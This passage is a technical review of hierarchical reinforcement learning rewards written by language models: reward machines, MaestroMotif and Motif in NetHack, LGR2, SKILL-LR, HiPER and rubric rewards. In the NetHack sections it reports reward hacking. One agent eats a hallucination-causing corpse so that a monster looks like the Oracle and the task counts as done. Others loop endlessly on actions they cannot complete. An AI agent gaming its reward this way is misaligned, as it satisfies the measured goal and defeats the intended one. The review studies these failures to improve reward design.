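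Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict the reward for whole tasks directly. In the drawer scene, agents collected high rewards from this network while scoring zero on the real task. Their own method avoided this problem, but it needs labels for every event. In the experiments, a hand-written labelling function supplied those labels.

Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, replace that function with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. One question is whether the agent's cell is on a red object. The answers train a small, fast network that labels events when the agent runs. Several of their instructions concern order or things to avoid:

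| Instruction | Best method without a machine | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: visit six objects, red before blue before green | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GeoGrid: visit red, blue and green in turn, avoiding triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3D room: collect six objects, red before blue before green | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3D room: collect three balls in colour order, never a box | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
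| 3D room: collect a ball, a box and another ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The figures are success rates, averaged over five training runs. The methods without a machine included using a vision-language model to judge progress or success on the whole instruction. Their policies had their own memory in these tasks, so the RM-VLM agent's ability to remember doesn't by itself explain the difference.

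This is better evidence about behavioural instructions than ARM-FM's tests provide. But the instruction here is the whole task, so no separate task reward gives the agent a reason to take a short cut, and an agent that touches a triangle fails the task. The researchers also trained these agents on machines and events that experts wrote, and tested the language model's machines separately.

### When a label is wrong

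A mistaken label does more damage in a reward machine than in a flat reward function, where misreading one image makes only one reward wrong. If a labelling function wrongly indicates that the robot has delivered food, the ordering machine moves to the state "food last" and stays there. It then penalises the robot for starting with medicine, which the instruction allows.

Parac and Ardon measured this by flipping labels at random in the GeoGrid task with six objects:

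| Chance that each label is wrong | Episodes that reach a wrong machine state | Success if the machine trusts every label | Success with a belief over states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The last column shows their remedy, which replaces the single machine state with a probability for each state. When a new label arrives, the probability of machine state u′ becomes proportional to

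Σ_u b(u) · C(u, u′, label)

where b(u) is the old probability of state u, and C is the chance that the machine moves from u to u′ and the detector produces this label. C takes into account how often the detector is wrong and which events can occur together. In one worked example, the detector reports "red" but no shape, although every object has both. A machine waiting for a red object would normally move on. With typical error rates, the belief stays 94% on the old state.

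This requires knowing the error rates, which the researchers estimated from trajectories with true labels. It also can't compensate for a very poor detector. In a robot scene with a drawer and a window, the vision-language model judged whether the window was fully open with 59% accuracy, which is worse than always answering no. When the instruction was to close and lock both, the agent succeeded in 53% of episodes, compared with 97% with true labels. A different learning algorithm raised the success rate from 53% to 92% with the same rewards, so the result doesn't depend only on label quality.

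### Errors in translating the sentence

Perfect labels don't help if the reward machine encodes the wrong rule. One way to turn a sentence into a reward machine is to translate it into temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", which software can then compile into the machine. NL2TL and nl2spec use language models for this translation, and nl2spec does it interactively. Parac and Ardon point out that such systems translate one instruction at a time, usually with events someone has already defined.

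The ordering rule shows how a small change in a formula changes the instruction:

| Formula, in words | Accepted orders of two food and two medical packs |
|---|---|
| No medicine until no food is waiting, or no food until no medicine is waiting | Both obedient orders |
| No medicine until no food is waiting | Only food, food, medicine, medicine |
| No medicine until the robot has delivered food | Every order that starts with food |

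The middle formula is too strict, and the last is too strict and too loose because it forbids starting with medicine but allows the robot to switch back and forth. All three are valid formulas, so a syntax check cannot find these mistakes.

Parac and Ardon tested their own translation, which writes machines directly, by comparing each machine with an expert's. They counted two machines as equivalent if both accepted the same shortest sequences of events, up to 15 steps. This is a stricter test than asking a language model to judge them. When the model also had to define the events, 114 of 120 machines were equivalent to the expert's, and the other six were malformed. When an expert supplied the events, all 120 were equivalent.

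These figures depend on asking the model to split the instruction into independent parts and write a small machine for each, which a program then combines. When the model wrote one machine for the whole instruction, only 87 of 120 machines were equivalent, even with the expert's events. It failed every time on three robot tasks whose steps could be done in more than one order, such as opening both a drawer and a window.

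This problem could also arise with behavioural specifications, which often forbid some orderings and leave the rest to the agent. Splitting the instruction removed the problem here, but "finish one type before starting the other" does not split into independent parts, because the first delivery determines what may follow.

Li and colleagues also report that OpenAI's o3 model could translate descriptions of their GeoGrid tasks into machines without extra training. In both studies, the instructions were short and named the objects and colours in the scene. An instruction to a robot such as "keep the supplies organised" gives the model much less information.

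### Is this a different line of work from HRDL?

Qian and colleagues describe reward machines as related to HRDL but conceptually distinct. They argue that work on reward machines uses a known reward structure to make learning more efficient and doesn't study how people could specify that structure.

This is a fair description of the learning algorithms, which all start from a finished machine, but less so of the machines themselves. Toro Icarte and colleagues present them first as a way to specify rewards, and discuss translating other formal languages into them. ARM-FM, which appeared four months before HRDL, generates a machine directly from a person's description. In both lines of work, a language model now writes a structured reward, and ARM-FM and L2HR used the same model for most of their experiments.

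HRDL still differs from ARM-FM in that it formally separates the task reward, the pseudo-reward and the designed reward, and evaluates agents on how they behave. ARM-FM adds its machine's reward to the environment's and tests only whether agents complete the task. L2HR also needs people to provide options and a pseudo-reward for each, while a reward machine needs them to provide a detector for every event. In a simulator, all of these can be short pieces of code. On a physical robot, detectors may be harder to build, though an option such as "deliver food" also needs a way to tell when it has ended.

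Parac and Ardon plan to extend their method to hierarchies of reward machines, in which one machine can call another as a step. A designer could then write "deliver one pack safely" once and use it inside a machine that controls the order. A designer could also give L2HR's high-level reward the machine state in place of the previous option, which would combine the machine's longer memory with L2HR's access to the current option. None of these papers tests that combination or compares the two methods on the same instructions.

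## MaestroMotif: skill rewards learned from a language model's comparisons

Reward code and reward machines both need a program that can detect whatever the instruction mentions. Such a program is easy to write for "delivered food" but much harder for "explore this level and survive", which may mean opening a door, fighting or running away. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) learns the reward for each skill (the paper's term for an option) from a language model's comparisons of moments in play. It uses generated code only to start, stop and choose skills.

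The MaestroMotif paper tests its system in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map for each playthrough. The player explores level after level, fights monsters, and comes across shopkeepers and altars. A side branch called the Gnomish Mines starts on one of levels 2 to 4 of the main dungeon.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The rewards come from an earlier system, Motif. NetHack displays a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10 to 20% of its screens. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took about 500,000 pairs of these messages from recorded games. They asked Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which message in each pair better fitted a stated preference. The model could also answer "neither". It never chooses an action in the game, so it doesn't need to understand the controls.

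A small neural network r then learns to give each message a score that agrees with these answers. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Training adjusts r to reduce the loss, −log P, of the language model's answer. Suppose "You descend the stairs" has a score of 1 and "It's a wall" has a score of 0. The formula gives the stairs a probability of 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.73. If the language model chose the stairs, the loss is 0.31, and widening the gap between the scores to 2 lowers it to 0.13. If it chose the wall, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the wall's score relative to the stairs'. If it answered "neither", training moves the two scores closer together.

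Scores of 11 and 10 would give the same probability as 1 and 0, so only the gap between scores matters. The gap measures how consistently the language model chose one message over the other, which can differ from how much better that message is. If it chose the stairs in 90 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, and if it chose them in 99 of 100, the gap is about 4.6. A trivial preference that the language model always expresses can therefore produce a larger gap than an important one on which its answers vary.

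Before training an agent, the researchers rescale the scores and set every score below a threshold to zero, which in Motif removes the lower half. They also divide each reward by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. A message gives an eighth of its score the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time, so the total reward from repeating it forever is only about 1.2 times the first reward.

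An agent trained on Motif's reward alone reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and it behaved more as a person would expect. For example, killing the player's own pet earns points, and agents trained on the score did it in 99.4% of games. Agents trained on Motif's reward did it in 33.4% of games, although the rate varied widely between runs. Nobody had written a rule about pets. A language model's judgment can add unstated expectations of this kind to a reward without a programmer having to think of them.

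Changing the stated preference also changed the agent's behaviour. Compared with a prompt that stated no preference, asking for gold led the agent to collect 106% more gold, and asking for combat led to 150% more kills. Asking the agent to go down the dungeon led to only 17% more descents.

### From five descriptions to a working agent

MaestroMotif applies this method to several skills at once. The researchers chose five. The Discoverer explores the current level, the Descender and Ascender find stairs down and up, the Merchant deals with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items are cursed. The system then works as follows:

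1. A person describes each skill in a sentence or two. Llama 3.1 70B compares pairs of observations against each description, and a separate reward model learns from each set of answers.
2. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes code that determines when each skill may start and when it stops.
3. The same model writes a program that chooses skills during training, from a description such as "alternate between going down and going up, and use the Merchant when there is a shopkeeper".
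4. All five skills train together on their own learned rewards. They share one neural network, which receives the number of the current skill as an input.
5. When a person gives a new instruction, the larger model writes a new selection program. The skills stay as they are, and nothing trains again.

In step 5 the language model also writes a test that simulates the game. The model then reads the resulting sequence of skills and revises its program up to three times. A program takes about 9,000 tokens, which Klissarov and colleagues estimate costs a few cents and takes well under a minute.

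### Results in NetHack

The researchers compared MaestroMotif with agents trained separately for each task, which took several days of GPU time per task. One used a single Motif reward for the whole instruction. Another used embedding similarity, which rewards the agent when a numerical encoding of its observation is close to an encoding of the instruction. A third received the actual task reward plus the game score. The MaestroMotif figures are averages over the nine combinations of three training runs and three generated programs.

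| Task | MaestroMotif | Single Motif reward | Embedding similarity | Task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Reach the Delphi, on levels 5 to 9 | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown, deep in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transactions with shopkeepers, average number | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Items checked for curses, average number | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
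| Move between the first three levels until holding 20 gold and having beaten 25 monsters, then quit | 24.8% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Stay on level 1 until experience level 4, then sell an item and survive 300 steps | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Reach the Delphi, but only after finding the Mines and eating there when hungry | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

A language model that chose the game actions directly almost never succeeded at anything. Giving it, or the single Motif reward, all the text that MaestroMotif had received made no real difference on the navigation and interaction tasks, so MaestroMotif's gain on those tasks comes from dividing the work into skills.

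The comparison still gives MaestroMotif an advantage on the shop and altar tasks, because the researchers chose both the skills and the benchmark, and these tasks require what the Merchant and Worshipper skills were already trained to do. The last three rows are a better test of following new instructions, and the agent is far from reliable on them, with failure rates between 75% and 93%. No baseline used the same five skills with a learned high-level policy, so the results can't show whether a program chooses skills better than a trained policy would.

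Training the skills together was essential, because most never learned to earn their own reward when each had its own episodes. A Merchant that starts every game on the first level has to learn to explore before it can meet a shopkeeper. In joint training, the Discoverer and the staircase skills improve first and bring the agent to places where the Merchant can practise. Performance collapsed when each skill had its own output layer in the network. The researchers suspect that skills interfere with each other when they run at very different rates, since the Discoverer runs almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper.

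### Order as a program, manner as a reward

In HRDL's terms, MaestroMotif learns a low-level reward for every option and has no high-level reward. It turns an instruction about order into a program that picks options, not into a reward that the agent could trade off against other rewards.

For the delivery robot, the program would store the type of the last delivery and choose that type again while any packs of it remain. This doesn't require a bonus large enough to outweigh a three-step saving. The program would need one more variable to enforce "never three food deliveries in a row", a rule that the high-level reward in HRDL can't express. A new ordering rule takes effect as soon as the program is ready, while L2HR has to train a new high-level policy.

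Unlike a reward, the program doesn't weigh one thing against another. If following the rule takes 3 extra steps on one map and 60 on the next, the program follows it both times unless someone has coded an exception. The program also doesn't learn from results. A trained high-level policy can discover that a skill often fails in a certain part of the map, but the program will keep selecting it. Klissarov and colleagues suggest adapting the selection to experience, and ask what reward it should then maximise. They tentatively propose a Motif reward for each task, which would turn ordering instructions back into rewards.

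By contrast, an instruction about manner, such as "Don't carry packs through yellow cells", changes how a delivery skill works, so it needs new comparisons, a new reward model and more training. Without these, the user can only choose among the ways the existing skills already behave. The researchers acknowledge this limit and advise designers to plan the skills around the behaviours they will eventually want.

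A generated program can also be wrong. For the task of eating in the Mines before reaching the Delphi, the prompt explained how the branches connect, supplied functions for moving between them, and stated that the Discoverer finds food there. The published program sets a variable called `eaten_food` to true when it selects the Discoverer, before the agent has eaten anything, and never checks whether the agent is hungry. In a further step, the language model wrote code to read such variables from the game, so the version that ran may have behaved differently. The model's simulated test is unlikely to expose this kind of error, since the same model wrote both the program and the test.

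### Prohibitions that cost nothing

Several skill descriptions contain prohibitions. The Discoverer must "categorically refuse going up and down dungeon levels", and the Merchant must not steal. The language model can rank such events low, but MaestroMotif keeps only the top 15% of scores for most skills and the top 5% for the Discoverer. It sets the rest to zero, so a theft gets the same reward as a step across an empty room.

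The agent still has an indirect reason to avoid a forbidden act if the act would make it miss other rewards, but it has no reason to go out of its way to avoid one. A delivery robot trained like this would lose no reward by entering a yellow cell while carrying a pack, so it would still have a reason to take a short cut through yellow cells.

In the Motif experiments, for example, messages about kicking the player's kitten were among the lowest-scoring. The reward model had therefore learned that this was bad, but the threshold then removed the difference between these messages and others below it. Klissarov and colleagues accept this loss to reduce noise from mistaken comparisons.

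This also affects instructions about order. "Stay on level 1 until experience level 4" becomes a program that keeps selecting the Discoverer, but the learned policy determines whether the agent stays on level 1. If the agent goes down the stairs, the program can select the Ascender, but the agent has already broken the instruction.

### How much of a manner the judge can see

A message such as "You kill the newt!" reports an event but not how the agent brought it about, and most screens have no message. Motif's reward can therefore favour one kind of event over another, but it gives little guidance on the steps between events.

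MaestroMotif adds the player's statistics, including dungeon level and experience level, to each observation the language model compares, and describes them by how they have changed over the last 100 steps. The changes matter because the same status can have opposite meanings. A "hungry" player may have just recovered from fainting or may have been full a moment ago. Without the player's statistics, performance fell to almost 30% of the full system's, and leaving out only the changes caused a similar drop.

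The difference between two moments still doesn't show what happened between them. If an agent goes down a level and comes back within 100 steps, its change in level is zero, the same as if it had never left. A delivery robot's position and load before and after a trip don't show whether it crossed a yellow cell. Someone could add "yellow cells crossed while loaded" to the description, but that requires the kind of detector that learned rewards were meant to replace.

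Other learned rewards are based on a continuous stretch of behaviour. MineCLIP, a reward model for Minecraft that Klissarov and colleagues describe in their overview of hierarchical learning, scores 16 consecutive video frames against a text. That is long enough to recognise shearing a sheep but too short to capture the order of subtasks. The judge in the negotiation experiments read the whole transcript, but the Motif researchers considered this impractical for games that last thousands of steps.

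Another problem is that the language model compares single moments, while the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time. Suppose finding a staircase scores 2 and picking up an item scores 1. The language model would choose the staircase over an item every time, but it was never asked to compare one staircase with ten items. An agent that picks up ten different items earns five times as much as one that finds the staircase.

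### Agents that exploited these rewards

Dividing a message's reward by its number of appearances limits this problem when the message recurs. Without this division, Motif agents got stuck in endless loops. The language model favoured interacting with armour and weapons, which is sensible in NetHack, but the available actions didn't allow the agent to use them, so it kept trying. MaestroMotif counts only appearances in the last 20 steps, so a message earns its full reward again after 20 steps without appearing.

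The best-documented exploit arose when the researchers added Motif's reward to a task reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives at the Delphi. The agent succeeded in about 30% of games, on a task where earlier methods had made no progress without human demonstrations. But it almost never left the first level. It waited for a yellow mold, a type of monster, then killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster happened to look like the Oracle, which the environment counted as success.

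Agents trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive and fight well enough to reach a loophole in the task reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, where two rewards that each work acceptably alone produce unwanted behaviour when added together. HRDL also adds a designed reward to a task reward, so testing each reward separately would not be enough.

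Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning removed the exploit, and the agent learned to go down the dungeon instead. In a version of the task that counted success only when the agent wasn't hallucinating, Motif still made progress, though it succeeded less often. The same rewording made no significant difference when the goal was a high game score. The behaviour a prompt will produce is therefore hard to predict from its wording or from one successful test.

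Some unwanted rewards come from the language model following the description too literally. The combat prompt did not specify whom to fight, so the confirmation message for attacking the little dog rose in the ranking.

### Later work on the same division of labour

MaestroMotif fixes its skill descriptions before training and does not revise them. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) revises its descriptions using results from training. A language model writes each skill's preconditions and effects, along with code for its reward and for when it ends. Once an agent succeeds at a skill, the language model compares the first successful runs with the description and corrects it, for example if making an iron pickaxe takes more iron than the description listed.

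SCALAR also trains each skill on the rewards of the skills that follow, so an agent collecting iron learns not to finish with low health beside a monster. This addresses a weakness of HRDL and MAXQ, in which each subtask's policy ignores what comes after it. In Craftax, a simplified game in the style of Minecraft and NetHack, SCALAR collected a diamond in 88.2% of games, 1.9 times the rate of the best baseline.

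These corrections concern what a skill requires, and they use success as evidence. A run that collects the iron but ignores a person's wishes about how to do it still succeeds, so it would not reveal that those wishes were misread. A planner also orders skills by what each one requires, so the method does not test orders that a person merely prefers.

*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) replaces the selection program with a learned high-level policy. This policy sets weights on five prewritten reward functions, for exploring, going up, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience, rather than picking one skill at a time. A low-level policy then acts to maximise the weighted sum for up to 128 steps. After 40 billion steps in NetHack, this agent explored more of the dungeon than agents that chose one reward at a time or had no hierarchy. Making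 the high-level policy more or less far-sighted had little effect, so the researchers attribute the gain to better exploration.

This system uses no language, and its high-level policy sets the weights to maximize exploration. But weights would suit instructions about how to do a task better than a fixed set of skills does. If a delivery robot had trained with many different weights on avoiding yellow cells, a language model could set that weight from a new instruction without retraining the robot. Matthews and colleagues don't test this. They train both levels at the same time, whereas L2HR does not.

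## LGR2, SKILL-LR and HiPER: rewarding each level while both are learning

L2HR trains its low-level policies first and then keeps them fixed, so each subtask works the same way every time the high-level policy chooses it. Training both levels together avoids a separate training stage and lets each level adapt to the other. But the low-level policy keeps changing, so the high-level policy's past experience goes out of date.

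### How old experience misleads the high-level policy

Suppose the delivery robot starts with no skill at either level. The high-level policy picks "go to food" 90 times, and each time the low-level policy wanders until a 30-step limit ends the option. Each attempt leaves a record with a reward of −30 and a next state with the robot's hands empty. The low-level policy then learns to fetch the pack in six steps. Ten more attempts earn −6 each and end with the pack in hand. Over all 100 records, the average reward for "go to food" is −27.6, although the option now earns −6.

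Many algorithms learn from a store of old records like this, called a replay buffer, because new experience is hard to collect. In the example, the 90 old records have the wrong reward and the wrong next state for the current robot. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. It can also make a subtask look better than it is if the low-level policy gets worse at that subtask while learning another.

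### LGR2: replacing the stored rewards

Singh, Bhattacharyya and Namboodiri (2024), in *LGR2*, correct the rewards in the buffer with a reward function derived from language. Their agent has no named options. Every k steps, the high-level policy proposes a subgoal, such as a position for a robot's gripper, and the low-level policy typically loses 1 point for every step on which it is not close to that subgoal. Training goes as follows:

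1. Using the two prompts of Language to Rewards, GPT-3.5 turns an instruction into code that sets the parameters φ of a reward function, for example through calls such as `set_Gripper_Pos(x, y, z)`.
2. The agent acts, and each level stores its experience in its own buffer.
3. LGR2 replaces the reward in each high-level record with r_φ(s, g\*, g), where s is the state in which the high-level policy chose, g\* is the final goal and g is the proposed subgoal.
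4. LGR2 adds copies of these records in which a state that the robot actually reached takes the place of the final goal, and recomputes the reward. This technique, *hindsight experience replay*, turns some failures into examples of success at a different goal.

The new reward doesn't depend on what the low-level policy did. If r_φ were the negative distance from the subgoal to the final goal, a subgoal two cells short of the food would earn −2 whether the robot took six steps to reach it or never arrived.

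The designed reward d_H in HRDL is just as stable. A 5-point bonus for going to food after delivering food stays at 5 however long the trip takes. Rules about how the robot travels are harder to handle this way. The number of yellow cells the robot crosses depends on the low-level policy, so a high-level reward that penalizes crossing them will change as that policy learns.

LGR2 also leaves the next state in each record unchanged, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Because r_φ ignores whether the robot reached its subgoal, only the next state in the record shows this. In the delivery example, 90 of the 100 records would still show the robot empty-handed after "go to food".

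### Robot tasks and missing controls

The researchers tested LGR2 on four simulated tasks for a robot arm: moving through a random four-room maze, picking up a block and taking it to a target, putting a block in a bin, and opening a microwave door. For the block-carrying and microwave tasks, the low-level policy also learned from one demonstration.

A single-level agent with rewards from Language to Rewards made some progress in the maze and failed on the other tasks. SAGA, a hierarchical method that trains a second network to keep subgoals within the low-level policy's reach, did well in the maze but much worse on the other tasks. LGR2 also beat an otherwise identical hierarchical agent that used hindsight replay with the environment's own rewards. Without hindsight replay, LGR2 did poorly because its rewards derived from language were too sparse.

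Singh and colleagues plot the simulated success rates as curves and give no final values. In the abstract they claim success rates of over 55% on challenging tasks, but in their list of contributions they claim rates more than 55% higher than the baselines', a much stronger claim. The results on a physical arm are clearer. In 50 trials per task, LGR2 succeeded 60% of the time at moving the block and 50% at the bin task, while the single-level agent made no significant progress.

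These comparisons don't show that language was responsible. Any formula with the same three inputs would be equally stable, including a handwritten distance formula, and the researchers didn't test one. They also measured stability indirectly, reporting that the low-level policy ended up closer to the proposed subgoals under LGR2. This shows that the subgoals were achievable, but not that old records had become more accurate.

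The published code samples raise a further doubt. In the maze sample, GPT-3.5 repeated the three gripper positions from the example in its prompt. All three are above the table, although the task fixes the gripper at table height.

In all four tasks, the language described the goal, either where the object should end up or how far the microwave door should open. None of the prompts contained an instruction about how the agent should reach it.

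### SKILL-LR: rewards for the current subgoal

SKILL-LR, the system in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, addresses a different difficulty. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the agent has to work out which steps earned it. SKILL-LR spreads the reward over the steps according to the subgoal in progress:

1. A language model proposes several ways of dividing the task into subgoals. An agent trains with each, and SKILL-LR keeps the division with the highest average return.
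2. The language model writes several reward functions R(s, a, g), which score an action in the light of subgoal g. SKILL-LR tries them in the environment, and a second prompt asks the model to choose the best.
3. During training, CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well an image matches a text, identifies the current subgoal from each image.
4. A recurrent network F predicts the episode's return from the steps so far, using an encoding z of each step that is based on the chosen reward function. The agent's reward is the change in the prediction, F(z_{t+1}) − F(z_t).

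The fourth step is *return redistribution*. Suppose the prediction is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 once the agent has a key, 0.9 once it has opened a door and 1 at the goal. The agent receives 0.3 for the key, 0.4 for the door and 0.1 for reaching the goal, instead of a single reward at the end.

In the published algorithm, one policy chooses the actions and CLIP infers the subgoal, so there is no high-level policy to reward. The signal still shifts during training because CLIP and the return predictor keep learning alongside the policy.

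CLIP also needs training labels from a hand-written program, which reads the simulator's internal state and labels each image "pick up key", "open door" or "go to goal". Three short updates on these labels raised CLIP's training accuracy from 80.9% to 100%. Once trained, CLIP needs only images, but the designer still has to write something very like a labelling function first.

In DoorKey, these three subgoals worked better than the single instruction "go to goal", and better than five subgoals that added "navigate to key" and "navigate to door". More detailed instructions therefore don't necessarily make a task easier to learn.

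Over four training runs in DoorKey, SKILL-LR reached near-perfect success sooner than any other method. An agent with only the environment's reward learned most slowly, though it sometimes ended with a return about 5% higher. SKILL-LR also beat a version of itself whose rewards ignored the current subgoal, which is the best evidence that the subgoals helped.

In the BabyAI task Unlock-to-Unlock, the agent has to open two doors in sequence. SKILL-LR again learned fastest, but over only three runs. Two other redistribution methods produced invalid numbers in two runs each, and a third failed in all three. Apart from SKILL-LR, only the agent using the environment's reward alone trained reliably, so we can conclude little from this task about how SKILL-LR compares with a working redistribution method.

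The language model supplied the subtasks for a goal described in language. A requested order might not be followed in the first step, because SKILL-LR chooses between divisions by their return. It would choose a division that completes the deliveries faster over one that finishes the food first.

### What the variance and regret claims assume

*Skill-Latent Rewards* also contains two theoretical claims. The first is that dividing the return by subgoal reduces its variance, which should make learning more stable. The argument assumes that the contributions of different subgoals are uncorrelated with each other, and that the rewards at different steps are too.

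DoorKey violates the assumption about subgoals, because an agent without the key can't open the door. Suppose the key contributes 0.3 to the return and the door 0.4, and the agent earns either both rewards or neither, with equal probability. The separate variances, 0.0225 and 0.04, add up to 0.0625, but the variance of the total is 0.1225, almost twice as much. And if the redistributed rewards add up to the original return, dividing it differently can't change its variance.

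The second claim concerns regret, the reward that an agent loses while learning compared with the best policy. Let D be the number of dimensions needed to encode the whole task, D_g the number for one subgoal, |G| the number of subgoals, T the length of an episode and ℓ a logarithmic term that grows with the amount of training. The claim is that

T · |G| · √D_g · ℓ < T · D · √ℓ

because D_g is much smaller than D. That isn't enough, because the number of subgoals and the logarithm also count. With three subgoals, D_g = 4, D = 16 and ℓ = 17, the left side is 102T and the right side is about 66T. Both sides are also upper bounds with constants left out, so even when the inequality holds, it doesn't prove that SKILL-LR loses less reward. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

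### HiPER: credit for planning and for acting

In *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent is a language model that writes three things at every turn: KEEP or SWITCH, the current subgoal in words, and one action. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the agent might keep the subgoal "find a cup" for several turns and then switch to "clean the cup". The same model makes all three decisions, so both levels change with every update.

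HiPER avoids the stale-buffer problem by collecting new episodes with the current model for each round of training. To assign credit to each decision, it learns two estimates of future reward. V_high(s) applies when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal in state s, and V_low(s, o) applies when it is working on subgoal o.

- **Actions:** HiPER compares the estimate before an action with the reward received plus the estimate afterwards. For the last action under a subgoal, the later estimate is V_high, so the action also gets credit for leaving the agent in a good position.
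- **Subgoals:** HiPER treats everything done under one subgoal as a single step. The subgoal's credit is based on the total reward collected during that time plus the change in V_high, with the usual discount.
- **Switching:** The credit is (q − β) · (V_high(s) − V_low(s, o)), where q is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, β is the probability of switching and o is the old subgoal.

For example, suppose a new subgoal is expected to earn 6 points, the old one is expected to earn 4, and the agent switches 30% of the time. SWITCH then gets a credit of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and KEEP gets −0.6, so the agent becomes more likely to switch in similar situations.

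Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a household simulation in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. PPO, GRPO and GiGPO, the methods they compared it with, treat each turn as a separate decision and have no planning level. The figures are success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
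|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 82.8% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 85.4% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 95.3% | 97.4% | 71.4% | 83.3% |

HiPER's lead was large on tasks with several dependent parts. When the agent had to find two objects and put both away, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 95.5% of the time with HiPER and 79.2% with GiGPO.

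Part of the gain came from asking the model to write down a subgoal. With the smaller model on ALFWorld, using HiPER's prompt raised PPO's score from 68.2% to 81.3% and GiGPO's from 86.7% to 91.1%. HiPER scored about 4 points higher than GiGPO with the same prompt.

A small designed reward made a larger difference. Success in the environment earns 10 points, and HiPER subtracts 0.1 for a badly formatted answer. It also subtracts a penalty for every turn on which the agent chooses KEEP, to stop the agent from holding on to one subgoal for the whole episode. With a penalty of 0.3, the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld was 95.3%. Without the penalty, it was 76.6%, which is worse than PPO with the same prompt. The exact size mattered much less than having a penalty at all, since all the penalties from 0.1 to 0.5 gave success rates above 90%.

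The penalty for KEEP is a reward term for how the agent plans, but the researchers wrote it as a number in the code. The natural-language instructions described only the goal, not how to clean the cup, and the agent named its own subtasks.

HiPER's credit assignment would still suit such requests better than HRDL's in one respect, because a subgoal's credit includes every penalty the agent collects while pursuing it. HRDL keeps low-level penalties out of the high-level reward.

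### Written rubrics as rewards

People can state such requests as a rubric, a list of written criteria against which a language model grades an agent's work. Researchers already use rubrics to train language-model agents. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a judge score a research agent's final report from 0 to 4 on each criterion. *ARCO* (2026) instead grades individual steps and keeps revising the criteria as the agent learns.

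*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also rewards single steps, using criteria that a language model writes before training for each type of task. A step earns credit for revealing useful information or completing part of the task, and loses credit for being invalid. One part of the reward applies every time a step meets a criterion, and another applies only the first time. A ban on yellow cells would fit the repeated part, since each violation should reduce the reward. But the published criteria concern progress and valid actions, and the agent has only one level.

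The criteria in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) come closer to manner. A judge grades a planner's reasoning on points such as plan quality and the coherence of its steps, and these grades help train a reward model. But the criteria are general standards of good reasoning and would be the same for every user.

The closest system to a two-level rubric reward is SERA, which Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*. An agent can hand a subtask to a copy of itself, which can delegate in turn. Before the copy starts, the parent writes a few success criteria with weights that add up to 1. The same model later grades the result, and the copy's reward is

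s = g · Σ w_j c_j

where g is 1 if the copy completed the subtask and 0 otherwise, w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is its grade between 0 and 1. The parent earns a separate reward for delegating well: if the whole task succeeds, each delegation is credited with the share of the smallest subtasks that it covered. Lyu and colleagues report average gains of 5.38 and 13.14 points over strong recursive agents on two text-based benchmarks.

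The formula can include an instruction about manner. For the subtask "deliver both food packs", the delivery could have a weight of 0.7 and avoiding yellow cells a weight of 0.3. But SERA learns to write criteria by comparing several attempts at the same subtask, and it rewards a rubric for scoring successful attempts higher than failed ones. It learns nothing from two successful attempts, even if only one of them avoided the yellow cells. If an obedient attempt fails and a disobedient one succeeds, the yellow-cell criterion can reduce the score difference that training should increase. SERA would need a separate check of whether the agent obeyed the instruction to learn rubrics of this kind.

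None of these systems turns a person's instructions about manner into rewards for a planning level and an acting level that learn together. Two surveys of reinforcement learning for language models also suggest that this combination is missing. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes ArCHer, which estimates the value of whole turns at one level and trains the choice of individual words at the other, and PilotRL, which assigns credit first to plans, then to steps and then to words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers several more hierarchical methods, none of which uses rubrics or instructions about manner. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published example, although research on rubric rewards is moving quickly and a preprint would be easy to miss.

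## Weighing the instruction against the task: bonuses, shaping, rankings and limits

A tiny reward is enough to make the agent follow an instruction that doesn't make the task slower or harder. Otherwise, the agent has to trade the instruction off against the task, and the form of the designed reward determines how. L2HR uses the simplest form, a bonus or penalty added to the points for the task.

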